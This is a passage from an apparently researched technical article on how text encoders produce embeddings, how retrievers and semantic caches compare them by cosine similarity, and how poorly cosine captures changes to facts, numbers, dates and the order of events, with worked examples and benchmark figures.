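# How well the cosine similarity of text embeddings tracks meaning, and the attacks on retrieval and privacy that follow

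## How texts become vectors and how a retriever compares them

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text. The model that produces it is called an encoder, and a given encoder always produces lists of the same length, whether the text is a three-word query or a page of prose. The numbers are coordinates in a space of several hundred or several thousand dimensions, where texts on related subjects tend to land close together. A computer can therefore compare texts by arithmetic. Search engines do this to find passages that share hardly any words with the query, chatbots to look up documents before they answer, and caching software to check whether someone has already asked the same question. In each case, the software treats two texts as nearly the same in meaning if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

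In *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trace text embeddings back to latent semantic indexing, a method from 1990, and count at least 150 embedding models released in recent years. The overall architecture differs little between these models, so one description covers most of those in use.

### From tokens to a single vector

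An encoder first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector. It then passes these vectors through a stack of transformer layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, so "bank" can have different vectors in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. The vectors from the last layer are called token states.

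A text of 30 tokens yields 30 states and a text of 300 yields 300, which is awkward if the aim is to compare the two. Pooling reduces them to one vector, usually by a weighted sum:

$$e = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the state of token $i$, $n$ is the number of tokens, and $e$ is the embedding. The weights $\alpha_i$ are a design choice. Mean pooling sets every weight to $1/n$. First-token pooling puts all the weight on the first state, which belongs to a special marker that the encoder adds before the text. Last-token pooling puts all the weight on the final state.

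How much is lost by keeping only one token's state depends on the direction of attention. In encoder-only models such as BERT, each token attends to the tokens on both sides of it, so even the first state can carry information about the whole text. In decoder-only models such as GPT, which generate text, each token attends only to what came before, so only the last state draws on the whole text. Zhang and colleagues note that this state is the usual choice for such models. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), which adapted BERT to produce sentence vectors that can be compared by cosine, takes the mean of the states by default. Developers have since moved towards decoder-only models, which *Cropping outperforms dropout as an augmentation strategy* (2025) attributes to those models' more extensive pre-training.

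F2LLM-v2-80M, a small recent encoder with 80 million parameters, accepts up to 1,024 tokens and returns 320 numbers, while encoders built on language models of about seven billion parameters commonly return 4,096. The software cuts off words beyond the token limit before encoding the text, so they have no effect on the embedding. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, chose F2LLM partly for its last-token pooling, reasoning that an average over all the states might dilute a small factual change.

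### Cosine similarity and distance

The standard way to compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Doubling a vector doubles the dot product but does not change the cosine.

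As a made-up example, let $q = (1, 2, 2)$ be the embedding of a query, and let $a = (4, 2, 4)$ and $b = (2, 2, -1)$ be the embeddings of two passages. Their lengths are 3, 6 and 3. The dot product of $q$ and $a$ is $4 + 4 + 8 = 16$, so their cosine is $16/18$, or about 0.89. The dot product of $q$ and $b$ is $2 + 4 - 2 = 4$, so their cosine is $4/9$, or about 0.44. Passage $a$ is therefore the better match by cosine.

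Ordinary straight-line distance gives the opposite answer. The squared distance from $q$ to $a$ is 13 and from $q$ to $b$ only 10, because $a$ is a long vector and its tip lies far out. The disagreement disappears once all three vectors have length 1:

| Pair | Cosine | Squared distance, original vectors | Squared distance, after scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q$ and $a$ | 0.89 | 13 | 0.22 |
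| $q$ and $b$ | 0.44 | 10 | 1.11 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.44 | 29 | 1.11 |

This is no accident of the numbers. Expanding the squared distance between any two vectors gives

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2\,u \cdot v$$

and for vectors of length 1 the right-hand side is $2 - 2\cos(u, v)$. A higher cosine therefore always means a smaller distance. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, spells out the consequence for search: on vectors of length 1, both measures return the same neighbours in the same order. Some providers do the scaling themselves. According to OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ*, the company's embeddings arrive with length 1, so that a plain dot product already gives the cosine.

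The formula also shows that texts with a cosine near 1 are farther apart than the score suggests. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees and a distance of 0.14, where the largest possible distance is 2. At a cosine of 0.90, the angle is about 26 degrees and the distance is 0.45.

### Contrastive training

Pooling does not by itself make cosines useful. A language model learns to predict words, and nothing in that task requires two paraphrases to end up with similar vectors. Developers therefore train the encoder further on pairs of texts that belong together, using a contrastive loss. The usual one is InfoNCE, which *Yalda-Embedding* (2026) traces to an earlier method called contrastive predictive coding. For a query $q$, a matching text $d^+$ and a set of non-matching texts $d_j^-$, it is

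$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(q, d^+)/\tau)}{\exp(s(q, d^+)/\tau) + \sum_j \exp(s(q, d_j^-)/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is the similarity score, normally the cosine, and $\tau$ is a positive number called the temperature. The fraction behaves like the probability of picking the right text out of a line-up. If it is close to 1 the loss is close to 0, and if a wrong text outscores the match the loss is large. Training adjusts the encoder's parameters to lower $L$, which pulls the match towards the query and pushes the other texts away.

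The gradient of the loss pushes each wrong text away in proportion to its share of the denominator, so the wrong texts that score highest change the encoder most. For a query on tax law, a passage about the wrong tax changes the encoder more than a random passage about gardening. Developers call such near misses hard negatives, and *GRACE* (2025) treats finding them as critical to how well the method works.

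Temperature sets how sharply the loss reacts to a difference in cosine. With the toy vectors above, $a$ as the match and $b$ as the only wrong text, $\tau = 1$ gives a fraction of 0.61, which leaves a fair amount to correct. With $\tau = 0.05$, the value Adeola uses, the fraction is more than 0.999 and the pair contributes almost nothing further. Cosines need a small temperature because they cannot exceed 1. With one match and 127 wrong texts at $\tau = 1$, the fraction would reach only about 0.05 even if the match scored 1 and every other text scored -1.

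Most of the wrong texts come from the training batch itself. Each batch consists of matched pairs, and for each query, the matches of all the other queries serve as negatives. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) score $B$ questions against their $B$ passages to form a $B \times B$ table, in which the diagonal holds the matches and every other entry counts as wrong. They scored pairs with the raw dot product and no temperature. Larger batches supply more negatives, and E5, a family of encoders, was trained with 32,768 pairs at a time. One drawback is that another query's passage may also be a good match, and the loss still pushes it away.

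The encoder learns which texts to treat as close from its matching pairs, so the choice of pairs matters more than any of this machinery. Some datasets pair a sentence with its paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues also list datasets that pair questions with passages that answer them, titles with the body of the page or the abstract, posts with their comments, and descriptions with computer code. Two texts can also form a pair because they have the same label in a classification dataset. A paraphrase repeats what the original states, but a title and an article share a topic, and a comment may contradict the post above it. Training often begins with up to billions of loosely related pairs from the web and ends with a much smaller, cleaner set. The learned relation is therefore closer to belonging together than to having the same meaning.

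### Dense retrieval, step by step

Older search systems score a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words; BM25 is the best-known formula of this kind. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate where that struggles with a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage with the answer names the actor who played "the villain Sauron". An encoder that has learned to put "bad guy" near "villain" can still connect the two. Dense retrieval builds a search system on that ability:

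1. The operator splits the collection into passages. Karpukhin and colleagues cut English Wikipedia into blocks of 100 words, which gave them about 21 million.
2. The encoder turns every passage into an embedding, and the software stores the results in an index that supports fast search. This happens once, before anybody asks anything.
3. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into an embedding too. Some systems use a second encoder for queries, trained jointly with the first.
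4. The software scores the query's embedding against the stored ones, by cosine or dot product, and ranks the passages.
5. It returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores. This is top-$k$ retrieval, and $k$ is typically between 20 and 100 in the Wikipedia system.

Encoding the query and the passage separately makes the method practical, because a new query requires only one run of the encoder and a search through the index. A model that processed both texts together could compare each word of the query with each word of the passage, but it would have to run again for every passage. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) describe the separate design as the most common one among dense retrievers in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*.

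Top-$k$ retrieval selects passages by rank alone. It returns $k$ passages even when nothing in the collection answers the query, and it returns any passage that outscores the rest, regardless of who wrote it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) puts the retrieved passages into a language model's prompt so that the model can answer from material it was not trained on. The embeddings are often stored in a vector database run by another company. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes arrangements in which the data's owner sends that company only the vectors and keeps the texts.

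A semantic cache uses the same comparison. It stores past queries with their answers, and when a new query's embedding is close enough to a stored one, it returns the old answer without running the language model. The cutoff is normally a fixed score threshold. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule as a hit when the cosine with the nearest stored query reaches the threshold and a miss otherwise. Lowering the threshold saves more calls to the model but returns more wrong answers. The cache in *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) has a default threshold of 0.90, so "weather India" and "India weather forecast", which score about 0.94, count as a match. Reusing the answer is harmless in that case, but a high score does not always mean that two texts involve the same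 facts. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) examines this problem in caches.

### Reading an embedding: probes and decoders

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and gives one number. Researchers need other tools to learn what a single embedding contains.

The simpler one is a probe, a small classifier that takes an embedding as input and predicts one property of the text. To test for tense, for instance, a researcher embeds many sentences whose tense is known and fits a weight for each coordinate, so that the weighted sum is positive for past tense and negative for present. The encoder stays fixed. If the probe then does well on new sentences, a simple weighted sum is enough to recover the tense from the embedding. Probes can also take a pair of embeddings. Adeola feeds two embeddings and their coordinate-by-coordinate differences to a logistic regression that predicts whether one sentence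 follows from the other.

A probe can detect a difference between two vectors that barely affects their cosine. For example, $(0.995, 0.1)$ and $(0.995, -0.1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but a probe can distinguish them by the sign of the second coordinate.

A decoder turns the vector back into text. (In "decoder-only model", the word refers instead to a network design.) Morris and colleagues frame the task as a search for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine with the given one. Because it is impossible to try every text, they train a language model on pairs of texts and embeddings to assign high probability to the original words given only the vector. To build these pairs, they only need to be able to submit texts to the encoder and receive their embeddings, without access to its parameters.

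## What a cosine score measures

A search engine or cache that takes a high cosine as a sign of shared meaning relies on a short argument:

1. Training places texts with the same meaning close together.
2. These two texts are close together.
3. So these two texts mean the same.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, states the first premise in its usual form, that similar sentences end up as nearby vectors. Even if this were always true, the conclusion would not follow, because texts with different meanings could also be close. The argument needs the converse, that texts with nearby vectors have the same meaning. If texts with the same meaning are always close, then two texts that are far apart must differ in meaning, so the first premise does support an inference from a low score.

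Contrastive training also pushes non-matching texts apart, but this only partly trains the model to give high scores only to matching texts, because most of the wrong texts in a batch are matches for unrelated queries. A near-copy that changes one fact is pushed away only if the batch happens to contain one.

The loss also depends only on the differences between scores, not on their absolute levels. With a temperature of 0.05, a match at 0.95 and a single wrong text at 0.75, the fraction inside the logarithm is $1/(1 + e^{-4})$, or 0.98. Further training on this example therefore hardly moves the wrong text, even though 0.75 looks like a high score. Adding the same constant to every cosine would not change the loss, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

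A high score can still be good evidence that two texts are paraphrases, but how good depends on how common paraphrases are among the pairs being compared. Suppose, with made-up figures, that 95% of paraphrase pairs score above some threshold and only 2% of other pairs do. If one pair in 100 is a paraphrase, then among 10,000 pairs, 95 of the 100 paraphrases and 198 of the 9,900 other pairs score above the threshold. About a third of the pairs above the threshold are therefore paraphrases. If half the pairs compared were paraphrases, the figure would be 98% with the same encoder and threshold.

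### A model whose cosines are arbitrary

In some models the cosine is not even a fixed quantity, as Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024). They studied a linear recommender system, simple enough to solve exactly. A matrix $X$ records which users consumed which items. Training finds two smaller matrices $A$ and $B$ such that $XAB^\top$ is close to $X$. The rows of $B$ are the item embeddings, the rows of $XA$ are the user embeddings, and the dot product of a user and an item is the model's prediction for that pair. The training objective is

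$$\min_{A,B} \; \lVert X - XAB^\top \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert AB^\top \rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a regulariser, a penalty on large values that keeps the model from fitting noise, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Both terms depend on $A$ and $B$ only through the product $AB^\top$. Let $D$ be any diagonal matrix without zeros on its diagonal, and replace $A$ by $AD$ and $B$ by $BD^{-1}$. The product becomes $A D D^{-1} B^\top = AB^\top$, so the error, the penalty and every prediction stay the same. But the item embeddings are stretched along some coordinates and shrunk along others, which changes the angles between them.

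A made-up example with one user and two items shows how much:

| Version | User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Predictions | Cosine of the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, -1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Items' first coordinate tripled | (2/3, 1) | (3, 1) | (3, -1) | 3 and 1 | 0.8 |
| Items' second coordinate tripled | (2, 1/3) | (1, 3) | (1, -3) | 3 and 1 | -0.8 |

The objective gives no reason to prefer one row over another. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, Steck and colleagues find a choice of $D$ that makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0, while the model predicts as well as before. They call this result bizarre. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters and trained 50-dimensional embeddings. Three reasonable rescalings of those embeddings gave very different pictures of the clusters.

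A second common objective penalises $\lVert XA \rVert_F^2$ and $\lVert B \rVert_F^2$ separately. Stretching the item embeddings then increases their penalty, so $D$ can no longer be chosen freely. The solution is unique except for rotations, which don't change any cosine. The paper leaves open whether these unique cosines are also the best measure of similarity in meaning.

Steck and colleagues expect deep models to have similar problems or worse, because developers regularise different layers in different ways, but they do not derive or test this. The first remedy they propose is to train on cosine directly, which most current text encoders already do. If the loss contains the cosines, stretching a coordinate changes the loss, so $D$ can no longer be chosen freely.

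The argument applies better to retrievers trained on the raw dot product with separate encoders for queries and passages, such as the Wikipedia system of Karpukhin and colleagues. Multiplying each query coordinate by a factor and dividing the matching passage coordinate by the same factor leaves every query-passage score unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two passages. Someone who used cosine to find duplicates among such a system's passage embeddings would be relying on a number that training did not determine.

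### Why 0.9 means different things in different models

Training on cosine removes the arbitrary rescaling, but it leaves the overall level of the scores open. In many models, the embeddings crowd into a narrow range of directions, which researchers call anisotropy, and even unrelated texts then score high. Parupudi measured the average cosine between randomly chosen sentences for 19 encoders, along with the share of the total variance that falls on the single most variable coordinate. Six of them show the range:

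| Encoder | Trained to compare texts | Mean cosine of random pairs | Variance in the top coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | no | 0.954 | 8.4% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| BGE-large | yes | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |

With GPT-2 embeddings, a cosine of 0.9 would mean that two sentences are less alike than a random pair, but with all-mpnet-base the same score is far higher than unrelated sentences normally get.

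A simplified picture shows where the high baseline comes from. Suppose every embedding is the sum of one vector that all texts share and a part of its own at right angles to it, and that the texts' own parts all have the same length. Let $r$ be the cosine between the own parts of two texts, and $b$ the shared vector's portion of the squared length. Then

$$\cos(u, v) = b + (1 - b)\,r$$

Unrelated texts, with $r$ near 0, score $b$. If $b$ is 0.70, roughly the value for E5-large, a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an $r$ of only about 0.67. For BGE-large the same score corresponds to 0.86, and for all-mpnet-base to 0.90. Real embeddings are messier than this, but it is clear enough that a threshold tuned on one encoder should not be carried over to another. (A vector at the centre, pointing along the shared direction, would score $\sqrt{b}$ against every text, or 0.84 for a $b$ of 0.70, which matters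 for planted passages.)

In this picture, a high baseline does not change the ranking, because the cosine rises whenever $r$ rises. It only makes fixed thresholds unreliable. Ranking suffers when the differences between texts are concentrated in a few directions. The dot product sums the products of coordinates, so one coordinate with very large variation can outweigh the rest.

Parupudi tested when that happens by comparing cosine with 18 other measures that need no fitting, on seven datasets of labelled sentence pairs. Each measure's score is its Spearman correlation with the human labels, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Parupudi counts an encoder as crowded if one coordinate holds more than 1% of the variance. On the ten well-spread encoders, cosine averaged 0.602 and the best alternative added 0.001, which is within noise. On the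 nine crowded ones, cosine averaged 0.324 and the best alternative added 0.055. A measure that compares the rank order of the coordinates and ignores their size achieved nearly all of that gain.

Parupudi tested whether the dominant directions were responsible by removing the ten strongest from each crowded encoder. Cosine rose to 0.417, and the alternatives lost 87% of their advantage. Removing ten random directions cut the advantage by only 10%. The strongest directions may carry more than noise, so the test doesn't cleanly prove causation, but the random control makes the evidence fairly convincing.

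E5-large counts as well spread in this test despite its baseline of 0.70, and cosine works as well for it as any other measure. E5-Mistral has a much lower baseline but is crowded, although its developers trained it on cosine. So neither the training method nor the typical score of a random pair is enough to tell whether cosine will rank texts reliably. The variance has to be measured, which takes little compute. The evidence comes mostly from short English texts, so long documents may behave differently.

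"Reliable" here means only that no simple alternative does better, a modest standard. On STS-B, where people graded sentence pairs by degree of similarity, cosine reached 0.857 with the well-spread encoders. It reached only 0.236 on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs built by scrambling words, so that they overlap heavily whether or not they mean the same thing. Part of the gap arises because PAWS has yes-or-no labels, which limit even a perfect ranking to 0.87, but most of it reflects worse performance. None of the leading alternatives exceeded 0.236 on PAWS.

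### Does Euclidean distance do better?

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025) report in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures* that replacing cosine with Euclidean distance improved results by 24 to 66% on the same embeddings. They conclude that much of the trouble with embeddings comes from how the vectors are compared, not from the vectors themselves.

For vectors of length 1 this cannot be an improvement in ranking, because distance and cosine then put pairs in the same order. The gain must come from somewhere else, and the paper's own numbers show where. They concern computer code, encoded with a model called CodeBERT:

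| Pair of programs | Score should be | Cosine | Score from Euclidean distance | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, surface changes only | high | 0.998 | 0.688 | 31% |
| Same task in another programming language | high | 0.992 | 0.595 | 40% |
| Small edit that changes the behaviour | low | 0.999 | 0.758 | 24% |
| Solutions to different problems | low | 0.966 | 0.331 | 66% |

The 24% and 66% falls are in the last two rows, where a low score is correct, but scores also fell by 31% and 40% in the first two rows, where a high score is correct. The four kinds of pair keep the same order under both measures, and programs with changed behaviour still score highest, above programs that do the same thing. If the vectors differ in length, some individual pairs could have changed places without the averages showing it. But the dot products that Nikiema and colleagues list for CodeBERT equal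 the cosines to three decimals, as they would for vectors of length 1, and with such vectors no pair can change places.

The scale did change. Scores that cosine squeezed between 0.966 and 0.999 now run from 0.331 to 0.758, which makes them easier to read and a threshold easier to pick by eye. Any formula that stretches the top of the cosine scale would do the same. Parupudi found much the same with text. Fitting a single order-preserving rescaling to each measure shrank the spread in error between the measures about twentyfold.

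The claimed 24 to 66% advantage of Euclidean distance is not a good reason to switch from cosine, because it does not appear on ordinary text, even by the standard that Nikiema and colleagues use. They tested four text encoders on pairs with negations, antonyms and shuffled words, where a lower score is better. Switching from cosine to Euclidean distance raised the average score from 0.82 to 0.83 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and from 0.76 to 0.77 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and the other two encoders also did slightly worse. In Parupudi's larger comparison, Euclidean distance trailed cosine by 0.0002 on well-spread encoders and by 0.006 on crowded ones.

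### How well cosine tracks meaning on average

Cosine similarity can still be useful. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) compared five commercial encoders with four older measures based on shared words or characters. One test checked whether summaries that were more similar to their source text also received better ratings from people. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 0.682, and the best of the older measures, BM25, scored 0.591.

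Those figures combine two kinds of result, and a useless measure would get about 0.5 on both. The first is how often the measure agreed with people's choice of the better of two summaries, which was 71% of the time for text-embedding-3-large. The second is a correlation with ratings from 1 to 7, which the benchmark rescales so that 0.5 means no correlation. Before rescaling, the correlation is 0.39 with overall quality and 0.26 with factual accuracy. The encoder therefore beats word matching but correlates only weakly with human ratings, especially for factual accuracy. The raters were also judging quality, which is related to sameness of meaning but distinct from it.

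The encoders outperform BM25 by the widest margin when sorting texts by subject. Goel and colleagues grouped texts by similarity and compared the groups with known categories. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, text-embedding-3-large scored 0.443 and BM25 scored 0.209. Cosine is a good guide to topic, which is consistent with the use of loosely related pairs in training.

On the same benchmark's "information sensitivity" test, text-embedding-3-large scored 0.794, while Jaccard similarity (the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number found in either) scored 0.905. This result seems to count heavily against embeddings. The test inserts meaningless filler text into a document, or deletes part of it, and checks how closely the similarity follows the expected curve $1/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the size of the change as a proportion of the document. The score is 1 minus the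 average gap between the measured similarity and that curve.

For insertions, word overlap fits the curve almost by definition. If a document has $n$ distinct words and an edit adds $pn$ new ones, the two versions share $n$ of $n + pn$ words, so their Jaccard similarity is exactly $1/(1+p)$. Accordingly, Jaccard scored between 0.94 and 0.97 on the insertion tests, while text-embedding-3-large scored between 0.74 and 0.78. On the deletion tests the two scored about the same, with Jaccard at 0.83 to 0.87 and text-embedding-3-large at 0.81 to 0.88.

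The curve is also a doubtful target. An encoder that ignored the filler completely would give a similarity of 1 every time and score about 0.68, although a reader might say the document's content had not changed. The gap between 0.794 and 0.905 mostly shows that cosine does not track word counts. It is weak evidence that cosine misses changes of meaning, and there are better tests for that.

Tran (2026) compares cosine with sameness of meaning more directly. The paper, *perturber*, describes an IBM tool that makes small edits to texts, such as typos or a different style of quotation marks. To check that the edits preserved meaning, Tran had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, judge 313 pairs of original and edited texts, three times each. The Spearman correlation between embedding cosine and the rate of "same meaning" verdicts was 0.57. For edit distance, which counts changed characters, it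 was -0.37, so cosine tracked the verdicts more closely.

Tran regards a correlation of 0.57 as high enough to make cosine redundant beside the judge. That seems generous, because squaring the figure suggests that the two orderings share only about a third of their variation, so cosine and the judge could still disagree on many pairs. The sample is also limited, since all 313 pairs come from six input texts. And the judge is an imperfect standard, because it often marked character-level edits as changes of meaning when a person would still read the same sentence.

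### Thresholds as proof of equivalence

A correlation describes a whole collection of pairs, but a semantic cache has to judge one pair at a time, which it does by applying a threshold. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, test how reliable such judgments are, almost as a by-product. They were looking for rewordings of a question that keep its meaning but lead a language model to answer badly. Checking every candidate properly would have been impractical, so they used a minimum cosine with the original question as a simple filter.

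Candidates that passed the filter and produced a bad answer then faced a stricter check. A language model judged whether the two questions entailed each other, meaning that each follows from the other, with nothing important added or left out. The researchers repeated the procedure at six thresholds, with two small language models as the ones giving the answers. The share of these candidates that failed the check was:

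| Minimum cosine | Failed, with Gemma 3 1B | Failed, with Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 93% | 85% |
| 0.80 | 86% | 92% |
| 0.85 | 93% | 92% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 92% |
| 0.95 | 93% | 100% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 80% |

Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.95 made no visible difference. At 0.99 things improved, and Sharma and colleagues chose that value for their experiments, but most of the candidates still failed. (They give the failure rates at 0.99 as 60% and 67%. Those are shares of all the questions attempted, and dividing by the candidates that reached the check gives the higher figures in the table.)

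The candidates came from a search for wordings that cause trouble, and changing the meaning is one easy way to do that. The search therefore favoured bad pairs, so these percentages don't measure the error rate of an ordinary cache. The published rates also match only zero to three successes out of roughly 12 to 15 questions, so the improvement at 0.99 may amount to a couple of questions. The judge can err too, although two human annotators agreed with it fairly well on a sample of 150 items.

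The result is still evidence that a score above a threshold doesn't prove two texts mean the same thing, because the judge found dozens of pairs above the threshold that differed in meaning. It also suggests that a threshold that works on everyday queries gives little protection against pairs chosen to get past it.

Raising the threshold further would exclude real paraphrases. When Nikiema and colleagues replaced words with synonyms in short programming questions, the average cosine with the original was between 0.79 and 0.86, depending on the encoder. A cache with a threshold of 0.99 would miss nearly all such rewordings and match little beyond repeated queries. For three of the four encoders, sentences with a negation added or removed scored higher on average than those with synonyms, so a threshold low enough to admit the typical paraphrase would also admit the typical negation.

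## Edits that change a fact and barely move the score

Adding a negation or changing a number, date, place or name can make a text false while leaving almost every word in place. Researchers test encoders on these fact-altered near-copies in two ways. They can report the cosine between the original and the near-copy, although the same score means different things with different encoders. They can also add a faithful rewording and check whether it or the near-copy scores higher against the original. The second test needs no threshold, and it resembles retrieval, where only the ranking counts.

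### FOF-Bench: near-copies against faithful rewrites

Adeola built a large test of the second kind, called FOF-Bench. The source texts are passages of about 115 words from Wikipedia, research abstracts, short stories and reasoning exercises. A language model wrote two versions of each passage. The first could change the style, length and sentence structure but was supposed to keep every fact. The second kept nearly all the wording but changed one fact, for example by swapping a name, altering a number, reversing cause and effect or changing the order of events. In one abstract about charged particles near a magnesium surface, "magnesium" became "beryllium". After cleaning, 83,263 sets of three texts remained, and Adeola held back 8,327 of them for testing.

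With the encoder F2LLM-v2-80M, before any training on this data, the average cosine with the original was 0.9919 for the near-copy and 0.8269 for the faithful rewrite. The near-copy scored higher in 99.58% of the test cases, all but about 35. Adeola reports one average for all kinds of alteration, so the result doesn't show whether changed names are harder for the encoder than changed numbers.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the rewrites average 574 words and the originals 116, while the near-copies keep the original length. The rewrites may score lower because of their length or florid style, regardless of their facts. Nearly 17% of them also exceed F2LLM's token limit, so the encoder never processed their endings.

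Adeola checked whether length explains the gap by sorting the test cases by how much the rewrite had grown. In the quarter with the least growth (less than 3.56 times the original length), the near-copy scored 0.119 higher than the rewrite on average. In the quarter with the most growth (at least 6.70 times), it scored 0.217 higher. Length therefore explains a good part of the gap, but a large gap remains even where the rewrites grew least. This is only a partial answer, because rewrites in that quarter can still be three times as long as their originals. Adeola acknowledges as a limitation that the benchmark contains no rewrites of matched length.

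The rewrites may also not be entirely faithful. Adeola asked for expansions of 1.5 to 5 times, but a quarter of the rewrites in the test set grew at least 6.7 times, and nobody checked them by hand. One original mentions a woman who loves Bubble Witch, and its rewrite adds that Bubble Witch is a popular mobile game. A rewrite that adds claims should score somewhat lower.

Both problems probably inflate the 99.58%. They have no bearing on the 0.9919, which involves only the originals and the near-copies. (Some near-copies may have failed to change a fact, which would push that figure up, but it is unlikely that most of them did.)

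Adeola also tested F2LLM on DiSC, a collection of texts that each exist in several styles. The encoder gave a restyled version of the same text a higher score than a different text in 99.87% of comparisons, so its failure on FOF-Bench is specific to wrong texts that repeat the original's wording.

### Numbers and counts

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, isolated the effect of numbers with EmbedNum-1K, a set of 1,000 questions about finance. Each question has two candidate answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other gives the same investor 5%. The encoder is right if the correct answer has the higher cosine with the question, so guessing would score 50%. Half of the questions ask for a value above a threshold and half for one below. The researchers also made 17 variants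 of the set with the numbers in other formats, such as decimals and percentages.

Across 13 encoders, the average accuracy was 54%. On whole numbers from 1 to 999, each encoder scored between 50.6% and 53.7%, and with 1,000 questions such scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. Average accuracy was highest for decimals such as 0.8 (62%) and lowest for four-digit numbers (50%). NV-Embed-v2 had the highest single score, 74.2%, on those decimals. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56%, about five points more than the older kind.

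Deng and colleagues suspect that part of the trouble comes from splitting numbers into tokens. The encoder may receive "1,100" as three pieces, none of which shows how large the number is. But writing the numbers out as words, which avoids most of this splitting, helped only slightly.

An encoder can score near 50% even if it has kept the number. Another question is about price-to-earnings ratios above 200, and the answers give 220 and 180. Both are equally far from 200, so an encoder that recorded all three numbers perfectly and gave closer numbers higher scores would score the two answers the same. To succeed, it also has to place "above" nearer to large numbers and "below" nearer to small ones.

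The encoders did markedly better on "above" questions than on "below" questions, as one would expect if many of them tend to score the larger number higher regardless of the question. A rule that always picked the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, scoring exactly 50%. Whatever the reason, people do ask search engines such questions, and ranking by cosine would answer them little better than chance.

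In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues inserted each number from 1 to 1,000 into one sentence about a shareholder and used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to compare each version with the next. The cosines bunched up near 1. High scores are reasonable here, since a holding of 500 is nearly the same as a holding of 501. But the scores for the bare numbers did not bunch up in this way, so the shared words must have raised the scores for the full sentences. Removing the context from the original questions, leaving only the question of which number was above 200, also generally improved accuracy.

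### Dates, tense and the order of events

Dates cause a similar problem in search. Hassani, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPS*, give the example of a query about who led the World Health Organization between 2006 and 2017. A passage about a director who served at a different time fits the topic just as well as the right one. The researchers built a component that scores how well the time periods in two texts fit together and combined its score with the cosine. On three collections of time-related questions, the combination ranked passages better than cosine alone for every encoder they tried.

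The mix of cosine and time score that worked best on a validation sample from each collection gave the time score 60%, 80% and 30% of the total weight. In two of the three collections, the best ranking relied more on the time score than on the cosine. This is indirect evidence that cosine misses much of the information about time, though the collections consist of questions for which timing matters. Even with the time score added, only 25.4% of the right passages ranked first on the collection designed around passages with similar content and different dates, up from 19.9% for the best earlier system.

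Hassani and colleagues also point out that cosine is symmetric, while relevance in time often isn't. A passage about all of 2020 can suit a query about one day in that year, but a passage about that day is a poorer match for a query about the whole year. If the same encoder handles queries and passages, both pairs get the same cosine, however well the encoder represents dates.

Jina AI, a company that develops encoders, gives scores for one pair of sentences that differ in the order of events. In one, a woman eats dinner before she watches a film, and in the other she watches the film first. Their cosine similarity is 0.983 with one of the company's own encoders and 0.968 with BGE-base. This is only an illustration, since it is a single pair from a developer's website. The company also says that changing a verb's tense moves an embedding less than one might think, but it gives no scores for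 tense.

There is a more controlled test of related wording in an unexpected place. Lin (2026), in *Perceptual Reality Transformer*, studies how people describe unusual visual experiences, and wanted to know whether embeddings preserve details such as how long an experience lasted. The test uses seven pairs of sentence templates with opposite meanings, filled in with 24 different things a person might see. As in FOF-Bench, the encoder has to score a faithful paraphrase above a minimally altered sentence. For five of the templates, the small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (MiniLM for short) gave all-or-nothing results:

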